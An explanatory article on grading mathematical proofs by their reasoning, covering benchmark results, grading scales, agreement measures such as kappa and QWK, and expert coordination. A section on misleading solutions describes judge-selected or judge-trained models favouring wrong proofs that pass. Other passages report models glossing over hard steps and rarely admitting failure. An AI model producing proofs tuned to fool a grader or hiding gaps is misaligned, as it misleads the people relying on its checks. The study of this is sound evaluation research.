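# Grading mathematical reasoning instead of final answers, and how graders cope with solutions built to mislead

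## Right answers, valid reasoning and how grades are compared

Process-level grading marks a mathematical solution by whether its steps are valid and together establish the conclusion. Final-answer grading takes less work because the grader checks only whether the last line matches the known answer. The difference matters little for a sum in arithmetic but a great deal for a proof, where the question often states the conclusion already and the argument is all there is to grade.

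Interest in the subject has grown with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which now write mathematics faster than mathematicians can read it. Developers have tested their models, and partly trained them, on problems with short answers because a computer can check those instantly. A written solution has to be read, either by an expert or by an automated judge, which is a language model given the task of marking the solution or finding its errors. Either kind of grader can pass a wrong solution, called false acceptance, or fail a right one, called false rejection.

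### Two flawed solutions

Suppose a student has to find the smallest value of x + 4/x for positive x. The student tries x = 1, 2 and 3, gets 5, 4 and 13/3, and answers 4. The answer is right, so final-answer grading gives full marks. But the student checked only three values of x and didn't show that others, such as 1.7 or 40, can't give a lower result.

A valid proof deals with every positive x at once. Subtract 4 and put everything over x:

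x + 4/x − 4 = (x² − 4x + 4)/x = (x − 2)²/x.

The numerator is a square and the denominator is positive, so the difference is never negative, and it is zero only at x = 2. The minimum is therefore 4. The student's method fails when the question changes slightly. For x + 2/x, the same three trials give 3, 3 and 11/3, which suggests a minimum of 3, but the true minimum is 2√2, about 2.83, at x = √2.

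The second example is harder to catch, because it has the outward form of a proof. A tree, in graph theory, is a set of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges) so that the whole is connected and contains no closed loop. The claim is that every tree on n vertices has n − 1 edges. Here is a flawed proof by induction:

1. A tree with one vertex has no edges, so the claim holds for n = 1.
2. Assume that every tree on n vertices has n − 1 edges.
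3. Take such a tree and attach a new vertex to it by one new edge. The result is a tree with n + 1 vertices and n edges.
4. So the claim holds for n + 1, and by induction for every n.

Step 3 covers only larger trees formed by attaching a vertex to a smaller tree, but Step 4 is about every tree on n + 1 vertices. The missing fact is that every tree with at least two vertices has a leaf, a vertex with exactly one edge. The end vertex of a longest path must be a leaf, because a second edge from it would lead either back to the path, creating a loop that a tree can't have, or to a new vertex, giving a longer path. With this fact, the induction can instead start from an arbitrary tree on n + 1 vertices, remove a leaf, apply the assumption to the remaining tree, and put the leaf back.

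The omission matters, even though every tree does arise by attaching vertices, because the same pattern of argument also "proves" false claims. One such claim is that a graph is connected whenever it has at least two vertices and each vertex has at least one edge. This holds for two vertices. Attaching a new vertex to a connected graph leaves it connected, so by the reasoning above the claim holds for all sizes. But a graph with four vertices and two separate edges is a counterexample. It cannot be built by attaching a vertex to a smaller graph that meets the condition, because removing any of its vertices leaves another vertex with no edge.

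The tree induction has a decisive flaw, meaning an error or gap that leaves the conclusion unproved unless new mathematical work repairs it. Yet the proof need not contain any false statements. Its arithmetic and conclusion are correct, and even its unstated assumption is true. To find the flaw, a grader has to work out what the argument must establish and then check whether it does.

### How far scores fell when experts read the proofs

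In 2025, leading models did far worse when graded on full proofs than on final answers. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested eleven reasoning models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), starting within hours of the problems' release. The USAMO has six proof problems worth seven points each, for a total of 42. Every model attempted each problem four times, and two experts marked each problem independently. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 came first with an average of 12.6 points, or 30%, followed by Gemini-2.5-Pro with 10.3, o3 with 9.1 and o4-mini with 8.0. The other seven models averaged 2.0 or less and produced one perfect solution in 168 attempts. On contests that require only a numerical answer, such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), leading models of the time were already performing like top human competitors.

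The experts also recorded the first failure in each solution. Flawed logic was the most common kind, and models often called a step trivial when the proof depended on it. They also found patterns in small numerical cases and asserted them in general, which is the same mistake as in the x + 4/x example. Petrov and colleagues remark that this habit can work well enough when a problem needs only a numerical answer. QwQ made the opposite mistake on Problem 5. It correctly found that all even numbers satisfy the condition, then boxed only the number 2 as its final answer, apparently because training had accustomed it to problems with one boxed result. Models almost never admitted that they couldn't solve a problem, with the notable exceptions of two attempts by o3 on Problem 2.

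Comparing USAMO scores with AIME scores exaggerates the effect of the grading, because USAMO problems are also harder. Comparing both kinds of grading on the same problems avoids this. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) collected more than 5,000 model-written proofs, each marked correct or incorrect by one or two expert judges. For 112 problems with known final answers, they kept only the solutions that reached the right answer and had the judges read the reasoning. Gemini-2.5-Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini-2.5-Pro lost about 8% and o3 almost 30%, so that only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof. The size of the gap therefore depended on the model and could not be predicted from a ranking by final answers.

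Those figures are now out of date. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), MathArena's May 2026 account of its platform, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO. A jury of models graded the proofs, and people reviewed all the solutions. GPT-5.5 also scored 97% on that year's AIME, so the strongest model of that spring no longer had a gap between final-answer and proof scores on contest problems. Other models still had one, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 78.3% on final-answer contests and 47.0% on the USAMO, and the open model DeepSeek-v4-Pro scoring 76.1% and 60.7%. The contests again used different problems, so difficulty accounts for some of the difference.

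In July 2026 Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced full marks on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), as AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) reported. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems they have solved but not published, held its third round in October. According to First Proof (2026), the best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of ten problems and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven, while every submission from the one system built on an open-weight model contained major errors.

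The best evidence that recent models still sometimes reach right answers through bad reasoning comes from physics. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. They recorded whether each answer was right and where the first false step occurred. They found that 83 solutions had a wrong answer, 130 were right and free of error, and 24 had a right answer but contained a false step. Those 24 were about 16% of the 154 right answers.

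Most of those false steps did not undermine the argument for the answer. Eight occurred in an exploratory branch or were repaired before the end, seven concerned side remarks, and seven were calculation errors too small to change the result. The argument for the answer itself failed in only two solutions. Part of one question was whether a mute on a violin's bridge moves a certain resonance frequency up or down. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude decreases, and amplitude is a different quantity. The frequency goes down because the mute adds mass. The other question was how many values in a certain spectrum lie below 14. The model treated two of them as exactly equal when they are about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so the count was still right.

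Two in 237 is reassuring, but the figure needs careful interpretation. The lead author had to settle the label in 16 of the 24 cases. More important, Yeadon and colleagues counted false claims as errors, but not plausible claims whose justification was merely incomplete, so the tree induction could count as error-free. We can therefore learn little from their figure about gaps, which are a large part of what a grader of proofs has to find.

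*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) also reports gaps in AI solutions to research problems. Referees in First Proof's second round repeatedly found that the solutions worked through the routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or to a paper that did not contain the result. Models also still offer proofs of false statements. In one MathArena test, models were asked to prove 87 statements from recent research papers that people and models had altered to make them false. As of May 2026, GPT-5.5 avoided the trap 72% of the time, and the next-best model 38%.

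Much reading remains to be done. In early October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that 42% came with a complete certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. When they wrote, four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level.

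### The scales on which graders mark

Three kinds of scale recur in this field, and a score means little until one knows which of them the graders used.

The simplest grading scale is pass/fail, which the Open Proof Corpus uses. It is quick and gives a clear count of passes, but the grader must give a proof with one missing detail the same grade as either a perfect proof or a worthless one.

Olympiad graders give each solution a mark from 0 to 7. They work from a marking scheme, a list written for one problem of the steps that earn points and the faults that lose them, and often have a reference solution, a proof known to be correct, for comparison. An unfinished solution that makes real progress earns part of the marks. Official graders at the IMO of 2026 gave 30 of 42 points to the system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), one point above the cutoff for a gold medal. The *AutoFyn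 Technical Report* (2026) uses a stricter rule for the same six problems, giving 7 for a complete argument and 0 if any essential step lacks a proof. Claude Fable 5 completed the contest under that rule. Because the rule gives no partial marks, totals under it are not directly comparable with official ones.

For research problems, First Proof borrowed the categories of journal review. In the second round, at least two referees read each solution, and the editors then placed it in one of four classes:

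| Verdict | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any disagreement is about style | Pass |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are readily corrected | Pass |
| Major revisions | A flaw in carrying out the strategy that needs significant work | Fail |
| Reject | A strategy that is not clearly salvageable | Fail |

The line between minor and major revisions determines which solutions pass, and some referees wanted it made clearer. Abouzaid and colleagues told them to choose minor revisions for a solution with a mathematical error or gap if they were so confident that a mathematician in the area could fix it that they would not need to review the correction. A correct and comprehensible solution could not be graded lower than minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

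A pass on this scale therefore means less than it seems to. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, warns that "minor revisions" does not mean ready for publication. It also notes that the second round's headline figure, seven of ten problems with at least one passing solution, combines the results of four systems and is not the score of any one of them. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports ten passes on the same ten problems for its system, Ansatz, but one is a partial answer to a probability question. For the third round, First Proof introduced negative marks, so a system scores higher by submitting nothing than by submitting a wrong proof. Because the problems and the scale both changed, the survey advises against pooling the two rounds into one success rate.

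Graders who all read the tree induction correctly can still reach opposite verdicts if they use different scales. A pass/fail grader who insists on a complete argument fails it. An olympiad grader might award points for the base case and the edge count but withhold those for the leaf. A journal referee could reasonably decide that any graph theorist could supply the missing paragraph and ask for minor revisions, which counts as a pass.

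### Where misleading solutions come from

A solution can look right and be wrong for different reasons, and the reason affects what an experiment can show.

Errors are ordinarily honest, meaning that the writer, human or machine, tried to solve the problem but made a mistake or overlooked a gap. The physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected are of this kind, since nobody deliberately inserted errors into them. Honest errors show what graders encounter in practice, but someone must first find them, and if every expert misses a flaw, the proof is recorded in the data as correct.

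A planted flaw is an error deliberately put into a correct solution to test graders. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) started from correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO and matched each part to the points it earns in the marking scheme. They then chose a target mark at random and introduced subtle errors meant to lower the solution to that mark. The resulting set has 48 solutions with expert marks. With this method, the tester knows where the flaw is and how serious it should be, but an inserted flaw may not resemble the mistakes that solvers actually make.

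The third source is production for approval, where a judge's verdicts determine which solutions are kept or how a model is trained. A system might write fifty attempts and keep the one its judge marks highest, or developers might use a judge's marks as the reward in training. If some wrong proofs get high marks, the process will favour them along with the right ones, even if nobody intends to deceive. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), a study of methods for solving contest problems, recommends treating a divergence between automatic and human marks as a possible sign of this. Its automatic grader's marks correlated strongly with human judgement (r = 0.93), but the grader could be less accurate on AI-written solutions.

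An adversarial solution is a flawed solution that someone or something has made, selected or trained to be accepted as correct. A grader may not be able to tell from the text alone whether a flawed solution is adversarial or an honest mistake. The tree induction could come from a student who forgot about leaves, from a tester who deleted the paragraph about leaves from a good proof, or from a model whose judge had rewarded similar arguments before. The flaw is the same in each case, but the source affects how often such flaws appear and whether they cluster where the judge is weak. A judge's error rate on honest mistakes therefore does not carry over to solutions that the same judge has already selected.

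### Measuring agreement between graders

To find out whether an automated judge can replace an expert, researchers have both mark the same solutions and compare the results. The obvious measure is the agreement rate, the share of solutions that both mark the same way. It is easy to understand, but it can make a judge look much better than it is when most solutions deserve the same verdict.

Take 100 proofs and two graders who each fail 85 of them. They both fail 80, they both pass 10, and they disagree on the other 10. Their agreement rate is 90%. Now suppose instead that each had failed 85% of the proofs at random, without reading any. They would both fail 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% and both pass 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%, so they would agree on 74.5% by luck. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over luck the graders achieved:

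kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The lower figure in this example reflects disagreement about which proofs should pass. Of the 15 proofs that one grader passes, the other passes only 10. A grader who failed every proof without reading it would agree with either of them 85% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

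Judges for the Open Proof Corpus agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that two of them had marked, and 43% of all proofs in the corpus were correct. If both judges passed 43% of the shared proofs, chance agreement would be about 51% and kappa would be about 0.80. The agreement rate is almost the same as in the example above, but agreement beyond chance is much higher.

On a scale from 0 to 7, plain kappa has a further defect. It treats a 6 against a 7 as just as much of a disagreement as a 0 against a 7. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) corrects this by giving each pair of marks i and j the weight (i − j)²/49. A difference of one mark has weight 1/49, and a difference of seven has weight 1, so a single 0 against a 7 counts as much as 49 one-mark differences. The formula is

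QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ),

where wᵢⱼ is the weight, Oᵢⱼ is the number of solutions with mark i from one grader and j from the other, and Eᵢⱼ is the number one would expect if the marks of the two graders were unrelated. The 49 cancels, which gives a simpler reading. QWK compares the average squared difference between the graders with the average squared difference after shuffling one grader's marks among the solutions.

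Two other measures are in marks rather than on a scale up to 1. Mean absolute error is the average size of the difference, whichever way it goes. Marking bias is the judge's average mark minus the experts' average mark on the same solutions, so a positive bias means a generous judge. An invented example with four solutions shows how the measures can part company:

| | Marks on four solutions | Exact agreement | Mean absolute error | Marking bias | QWK |
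|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0, 0, 1, 7 | | | | |
| Judge A | 1, 1, 2, 6 | 0% | 1.0 | +0.5 | 0.92 |
| Judge B | 0, 0, 5, 7 | 75% | 1.0 | +1.0 | 0.79 |

Judge B matches the experts on three solutions out of four, so it scores far higher on exact agreement, but it gave 5 out of 7 to a solution worth 1. Judge A never matches the experts exactly but is never far off. The two have the same mean absolute error, and Judge A scores higher on QWK. That is probably the right ranking for a reader worried about convincing but false proofs.

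A weakness of QWK is that it depends on how widely the marks are spread. Suppose the experts give 0, 0, 1, 1 and a judge gives 1, 0, 1, 0. The judge is never more than one mark out, and the mean absolute error is only 0.5, yet QWK is 0 because randomly shuffling the judge's marks would, on average, match the experts equally well. In a batch of very weak solutions, like most of those from the 2025 USAMO, small errors can therefore produce a low QWK. Marking bias can also mislead, because generous and harsh errors cancel out, so a judge with a bias near zero may still make large errors.

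Agreement between human experts gives a sense of what values to expect. In the paper by Ospanov and colleagues, two expert annotators gave the 48 solutions with planted flaws the same mark 58% of the time and came within one mark 85% of the time. Their mean absolute error was 0.62 and their QWK was 0.76. The paper also cites 0.70 as an acceptable QWK for automated scoring in general education, but notes that this is not a universal rule.

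### What an acceptance is worth

Someone with an accepted proof would want to know how likely it is to be wrong, but none of these measures gives this directly. That probability depends on both the judge and the base rate, the share of correct proofs among all those the judge sees.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 proofs are right, and a judge accepts 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. It accepts 190 right proofs and 80 wrong ones, so about 30% of the proofs it accepts are wrong. Yet its verdict is correct on 910 of the 1,000 proofs, and its kappa against the truth is about 0.75, which many researchers would consider good.

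The same judge looks excellent on easier material. If 900 of the 1,000 proofs are right, it accepts 855 of them and 10 wrong ones, so only about 1% of its acceptances are false. A judge tested on problems that the solver usually gets right can therefore look more reliable than it will be on harder ones. For open problems, a low share of right proofs is realistic. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI's October release covered 372 of the 4,000 problems the company had posed to its model, or about 9%. If a model produces a proof for every problem and one in ten is right, this judge will accept 95 right proofs and 90 wrong ones out of every 1,000.

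## How expert graders reach a common mark

Those calculations treat the experts' verdict as the truth, but experts reach that verdict through a procedure. An organiser chooses the graders, tells them which omissions to forgive and usually gives them a marking scheme. Two graders may then read the same solution, compare marks and settle any difference. The procedure determines how often graders agree and how strongly their agreement suggests that the mark is right.

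### Coordination at the olympiad

The IMO has to mark students from many countries, each writing in their own language, by one standard. It does this through a process called coordination, whose steps are set out in its *General Regulations* (2025). Each country sends up to six students with a Leader and a Deputy Leader. The host provides a Chief Coordinator and, for each of the six problems, a Problem Captain and a group of coordinators.

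Work on the marking schemes begins before the contest. The Chief Coordinator directs their writing, and the Jury, which consists of all the Leaders and a chair, approves them. The Leaders therefore agree to how many points each kind of partial progress earns before they know which of their own students will need those points.

After the contest, the Leader and Deputy Leader mark their own team's solutions, while the coordinators mark the same solutions independently. Two coordinators then meet the country's representatives and try to agree on a whole-number mark from 0 to 7 for each student. Both sides sign the form once they agree. Unresolved cases go to the Problem Captain and then to the Chief Coordinator. A Leader who still objects can take the case to the Jury, which hears the Chief Coordinator's recommendation and decides by simple majority.

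A Leader can usually read the student's language but sees at most six solutions to each problem. Coordinators work on a single problem, so they can compare how students from different countries handled the same step. The IMO makes Leaders responsible for seeing that their students get fair scores consistent with the marking schemes, so in a close case they become advocates. To avoid having the host's coordinators judge the host's own students, the Leader and Deputy Leader of the country that proposed the problem coordinate those students' solutions, with the Problem Captain's help.

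This arrangement protects students better against harsh marks than against generous ones. A Leader who thinks the coordinators have missed a valid argument has every reason to show it to them, and can appeal to three further levels if they disagree. If the coordinators have missed a gap, the Leader may have missed it too, or may not feel inclined to mention it. A case goes to a higher level only when the two sides disagree. The Jury approves all scores at the end, but the regulations do not require anyone to reread a solution once both sides have signed off on its score.

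### What a marking scheme settles

Much of a marking scheme is convention. Olympiad graders give no marks for style. They mark a nearly complete solution down from 7 and a fragmentary one up from 0, and the points deducted for omitting a step need not equal the points awarded for that step alone. In an example from Evan Chen, who writes schemes for the US Ersatz Math Olympiad (USEMO), an otherwise complete proof by induction may lose one point for omitting the base case, but a student who writes only the base case does not necessarily earn that point. A scheme may also list several opening observations worth 1 or 2 points each, and a student who makes all of them often gets only the largest of these amounts, not the sum.

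Some conventions are specific to one contest. On his vEnhance blog, Chen describes an IMO tradition of giving no partial marks for an unfinished coordinate solution. He also worries that generous marking schemes encourage contestants to collect easy observations with no intention of solving the problem.

None of these rules follows from mathematics alone. Without them, two graders who understood a solution the same way could still give it 1 and 4. A scheme removes that kind of disagreement, but it doesn't necessarily make either grader better at finding errors. In the flawed tree induction, for instance, a scheme might cap the mark at 3 when the proof does not show that every larger tree arises from a smaller one. Graders who notice the gap will then give 3 or less, but a grader who misses it will give 7 and may believe that this follows the scheme. If the scheme names the gap, graders at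 least know where to look, but its writer can only name mistakes they foresaw.

### Pass or fail in the Open Proof Corpus

For the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues needed verdicts on thousands of AI-written proofs and could not ask anyone to spend hours on each. They recruited 13 judges who had competed at the IMO or reached the final stages of their country's selection for it. Only judges with the necessary background marked undergraduate problems. One experienced judge coordinated the grading, and a pilot round exposed unclear instructions before the main work began.

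The judges had official solutions where these existed, but no separate points scheme for each problem. Their one general rule was to pass a proof if it would earn at least 5 out of 7 in full marking. They could forgive a small calculation slip, an edge case that is easy to settle, or a step that follows without much reasoning. They had to fail a proof that called a step trivial when it was not immediately obvious, left out heavy algebra, generalised from a pattern without proof, or cited a result that a quick online search would not find.

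The instructions also put the burden of proof on the writer. The models had been told not to skip steps, so if one called a step trivial, judges had to assume that it did not know how to derive it. This spares judges from guessing what the writer knew, which two people could easily disagree about. But one judge might still think that the missing fact about leaves follows without much reasoning, while another might regard it as the main point of the exercise.

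For each proof, the judge gave a verdict with a short written justification and could comment on individual sentences. Judges could abstain if they lacked the expertise or found a solution too convoluted, and they could mark a verdict as uncertain. Both options keep guesses from looking like firm verdicts. Abstention also removes some of the hardest proofs, so the agreement rate covers only the proofs that judges felt able to mark.

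About 10% of the 5,062 proofs, or roughly 500, each went to two judges. The judges agreed on 90.4% of these, with a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points, and disagreed on about 48. The coordinator reviewed the disagreements to see whether the instructions had caused them. Most arose because one judge had overlooked an error, which clearer instructions could not have prevented. Judges marked fewer than 3% of all proofs in the corpus as uncertain, so they were probably often confident in a verdict that a colleague rejected. One would expect this confidence from a judge who had overlooked an error, because they would have no reason to doubt their verdict.

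Dekoninck and colleagues also used the agreement rate to estimate how often a single judge is wrong. If each judge errs with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, which gives p ≈ 0.05.

Most proofs in the corpus had only one judge, so an error rate of 5% would mean about 230 wrong labels among them. But the 5% figure assumes that judges err independently. Suppose instead that 4% of the proofs had a flaw so well hidden that every judge missed it, and that judges erred independently on the rest. The same 90.4% agreement would then mean an individual error rate of about 9%, and both judges would be wrong on about 4.3% of proofs instead of 0.3%. Agreement rates can't distinguish these two situations, because a flaw that both judges miss counts as agreement.

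### Did the AI summaries sway the judges?

After the judges had graded several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues began giving them a short summary of each proof and a list of up to four possible problems, the most serious first, both written by OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers instructed the model to flag anything doubtful, even steps it assessed as correct, and not to give a verdict. The judges reported that the lists made them faster and better at finding errors.

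Such a list could also lead judges to adopt o4-mini's opinions. To check this, the researchers had o4-mini mark proofs as a judge and compared its agreement with the human judges before and after the summaries were introduced. Agreement should have risen if the judges had begun to defer to the model, but the researchers found no significant difference. In experiments where an AI judge chose which proof to submit, they left the summaries out so that the same model's blind spots could not affect both the choice and the marking.

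The check is reassuring about deference, but the lists could still raise agreement between judges without moving either judge closer to o4-mini's overall verdicts. Two judges who read the same list will tend to find the same errors, and both may check steps that are not on it less carefully. Detecting this effect would require comparing the agreement between human judges with and without the lists, preferably on the same proofs.

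### Marks out of seven in ProofBench

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, wanted finer marks than pass or fail. Their dataset, ProofBench, has 435 proofs that o3, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 145 problems from six competitions. Five experts with experience at the level of a national olympiad or the Putnam, an undergraduate contest, graded proofs for the project on a scale from 0 to 7. Three of them graded the proofs in ProofBench.

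Competitions rarely publish their marking schemes, so the researchers had Gemini-2.5-Pro draft one for each problem from the official solutions. They based the first prompts on Chen's *Guidance for problem captains* (2025), which explains how to write an olympiad marking scheme. Each draft listed the steps that earn points, the observations that earn nothing and the faults that lose points.

One problem from the 2025 USAMO is to prove that a certain kind of polynomial has a nonreal root. The marking scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for showing that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position, 2 for deducing that a third polynomial has two consecutive zero coefficients, and 2 for proving that such a polynomial can't have only distinct real roots. If the proof in the last step is flawed, a solution can get at most 5 of the 7 points.

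The experts judged about 85% of the schemes in the dataset to be reasonable and of high quality. Their comments on the drafts explain why the researchers told graders to treat a scheme as a guide, not a checklist. The most serious complaint was that many drafts gave points for stating a lemma or formula without proving it or showing why it mattered. Some drafts also took points off for minor calculation errors, although the prompt prohibited this.

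The AI drafts also tended to follow the official solution step by step. For a problem from the 2024 USEMO, they gave partial credit for completing steps of that solution, whereas Chen's own scheme gave it according to how strong a bound the student had proved, by any method. A grader who applied the drafts strictly could give almost nothing to a student who had proved a good bound in another way, and too much to one who had copied the outline of the official proof without making it work. Graders can avoid both mistakes by treating the scheme as a guide, but this brings back some of the personal judgement that schemes are supposed to remove.

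To keep that judgement consistent, two experts first marked 108 solutions independently, discussed their differences and refined the rules. In the main round, graders had the problem, the reference solutions, the marking scheme and, if they wanted it, an AI-generated judgement of the proof. Two experts marked every solution to the 2025 problems and to the problems from two regional olympiads, about 40% of all solutions.

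The project page of Ma and colleagues puts the graders' agreement at over 90% without defining agreement. The revised paper gives 87.5% and counts two marks as agreeing if they differ by at most one point, so a grader who considers a proof complete and gives it 7 agrees with one who finds a fault and gives it 6.

The measured rate of agreement depends heavily on the tolerance. The annotators in the study by Ospanov and colleagues came within one mark of each other far more often than they gave the same mark. Close agreement is also easier when many marks are low. The median mark in ProofBench is 1, so at least half the marks are 0 or 1. If these marks were paired at random, both marks would be 0 or 1 in at least a quarter of the pairs, which would put them within one mark of each other.

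For the same reason, 87.5% in ProofBench and 90.4% in the Open Proof Corpus do not measure the same thing. Some pairs of marks count as agreement under one definition but not under the other:

| Marks from two graders | Within one point | Same verdict if 5 is a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3 | No | Yes, both fail |
| 4 and 5 | Yes | No |
| 5 and 7 | No | Yes, both pass |
| 6 and 7 | Yes | Yes, both pass |

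### Consensus on a mistake

When two marks in ProofBench differed by more than one point, the graders discussed their reasons. Ma and colleagues divided the scale into four bands: 0 for an incorrect solution, 1 to 3 for some real progress, 4 to 6 for a proof that is almost finished, and 7 for one with nothing wrong. The two graders had to agree on the band, and on the exact mark if 0 or 7 was in question. This rule directs graders to discuss whether the proof works before they argue over a single point.

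Such a discussion can prevent a wrong mark only when one grader has found a flaw that the other missed. Suppose that each of two graders misses a certain kind of flaw one time in five, independently. Both find it in 64% of cases, only one finds it in 32%, and neither does in 4%. When only one finds it, that grader can point to the faulty line and the other can check it. When neither finds it, both give full marks and have nothing to discuss. If graders tend to miss this kind of flaw together, the share of cases in which both miss it can rise as high as 20%.

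A grader who has found a flaw can also be talked out of it. In the tree induction, one grader might object that the proof never shows that a larger tree has a leaf. The other can reply that every tree with at least two vertices has one. That is true, but the objection is about what the proof establishes. Gaps of this kind are easy to argue away because the missing statement is true and both graders know it. A more senior or confident colleague may well win the argument.

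Independent marking before the discussion, which the IMO requires, gives some protection because each grader commits to a mark before hearing the other's. When ProofBench used two experts, they also marked independently, but they worked together in shared meeting rooms with the same scheme and, if they chose, the same AI judgement. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that a mark is right than agreement between graders who worked apart. Readers also can't tell whether both graders gave an agreed 7 from the start or one of them first gave a 3, unless the researchers publish the original marks as well.

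## Where expert graders disagree and why

When two graders' initial marks differ, one has often missed an error, and the disagreement ends once the other points to the faulty line. Other disagreements persist after discussion because both graders have read the proof correctly but judge it differently. They may disagree about how serious a gap is, which results a solution may cite, or how much credit partial progress or an unfamiliar method deserves.

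### One gap, two readings

Suppose a graph theorist and a lecturer on a first course in proof both notice the gap in the tree induction. The graph theorist can easily supply the missing lines and sees a routine omission. The lecturer set the problem to test whether students would think of those lines, and considers them the most important part of the proof. Both graders have read the solution correctly, so they can't settle the disagreement by pointing to a line in it.

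If the student adds that every tree with at least two vertices has a leaf "by a standard theorem", most graders would probably accept this. But the edge count that the student has to prove is also a standard theorem, and citing it would leave nothing to grade. The limit on what a student may cite has to lie somewhere between these two theorems, and it depends on the course or contest. *QEDBench* (2026), which applies two rubrics to university-level proofs, also checks whether AI solutions rely on theorems from beyond the course.

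A student could also avoid induction by choosing one vertex as the root and pairing every other vertex with the first edge on its path to the root. This uses each edge exactly once, so there are n − 1 edges. One grader may accept these two sentences as a complete proof, while another may want a reason why no edge is left over, especially if the marking scheme covers only induction. Graders also disagree about partial credit. For the flawed induction, one might give 3 points for the base case and the correct edge count, while another might give 1 because those parts were never in doubt.

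Written rules help, but graders who follow different rules can reach different verdicts on the same solution. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) has one rule for olympiad solutions and another for research problems. Under the olympiad rule, an error is substantial if a nontrivial argument that the result needs is missing or invalid, and minor if a competent reader can readily supply the detail. Under the more lenient research rule, a gap is minor even when the omitted derivation is nontrivial, as long as the solution states the needed claim and gives a coherent route to it, and the grader has found no reason why the route fails.

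Suppose the only reason given in the tree proof for why every larger tree arises by attaching a vertex was that "the end of a longest path is a leaf". Under the research rule, the gap is minor because the claim and the method of proving it are both there. Under the olympiad rule, the grader still has to decide whether the missing check is a nontrivial argument or a routine detail, which is what the graph theorist and the lecturer disagreed about.

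### Mathematicians judging short proofs

In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether a short argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. Roughly a quarter said it was, and the rest said it was not. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians. Across the whole group, those who rejected the argument were more confident than those who accepted it.

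Perhaps the mathematicians who accepted the argument had not read it carefully enough. To test this, Inglis and colleagues showed them a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, and asked them to judge it again. Most kept their verdict. Some may have been reluctant to change an answer they had just given, but oversight alone can't explain why they still disagreed after seeing the objection.

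Mathematicians who share a standard may also disagree because they make different assumptions about who wrote the proof and for whom. In *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof* (2008), Weber watched eight mathematicians judge purported proofs and then interviewed them. They checked some steps formally, convinced themselves of others by informal argument, and tested some on examples. Their methods depended on the branch of mathematics and on whether a student or a mathematician had written the proof.

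In a small interview study, *How mathematicians assign points to student proofs*, Miller, Infante and Weber (2018) found that mathematicians gave the same proof different marks and based their marks partly on what they thought the student understood. A grader who believes the student could have filled a gap may take off little or nothing for it, while another may read the same gap as a sign of confusion.

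Weber and Czocher (2019) give the best evidence that wide disagreement is unusual. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, they asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians largely agreed that the proofs using standard methods were valid. They disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, and they knew that colleagues might not share their view. Inglis and colleagues' result comes from a single argument, so it shows how far mathematicians can disagree but not how often they do.

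Graders find it harder to supply context when an AI system wrote the proof. A referee can usually assume that a colleague who calls a step routine knows how to do it. The Open Proof Corpus told its judges to assume that a model which calls a step routine does not know how to do it. Graders without such an instruction have to decide for themselves how much to trust the writer.

### First Proof's second batch

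Research proofs are much longer than the arguments in these studies, and few people are qualified to judge any given one. First Proof's second batch, in June 2026, shows how often such specialists disagree. The mathematicians who contributed its ten problems had solved each in at most eight pages. Four AI systems attempted the problems. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses, programs that call AI models many times and have them check the work. The harnesses were ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, the Moonshot Harness from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton. ProofCouncil returned nothing on Problem 6, which left 39 solutions to grade.

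Abouzaid and colleagues recruited 30 referees, three for each problem, and assigned two or three to each solution depending on how intricate it looked. The referees met at Harvard for two days and did not know which system had written which solution. They could ask one another to clarify mathematical points but had to make their own judgements. Each referee recommended one of First Proof's four classes, and the editors then made a single decision based on the reports.

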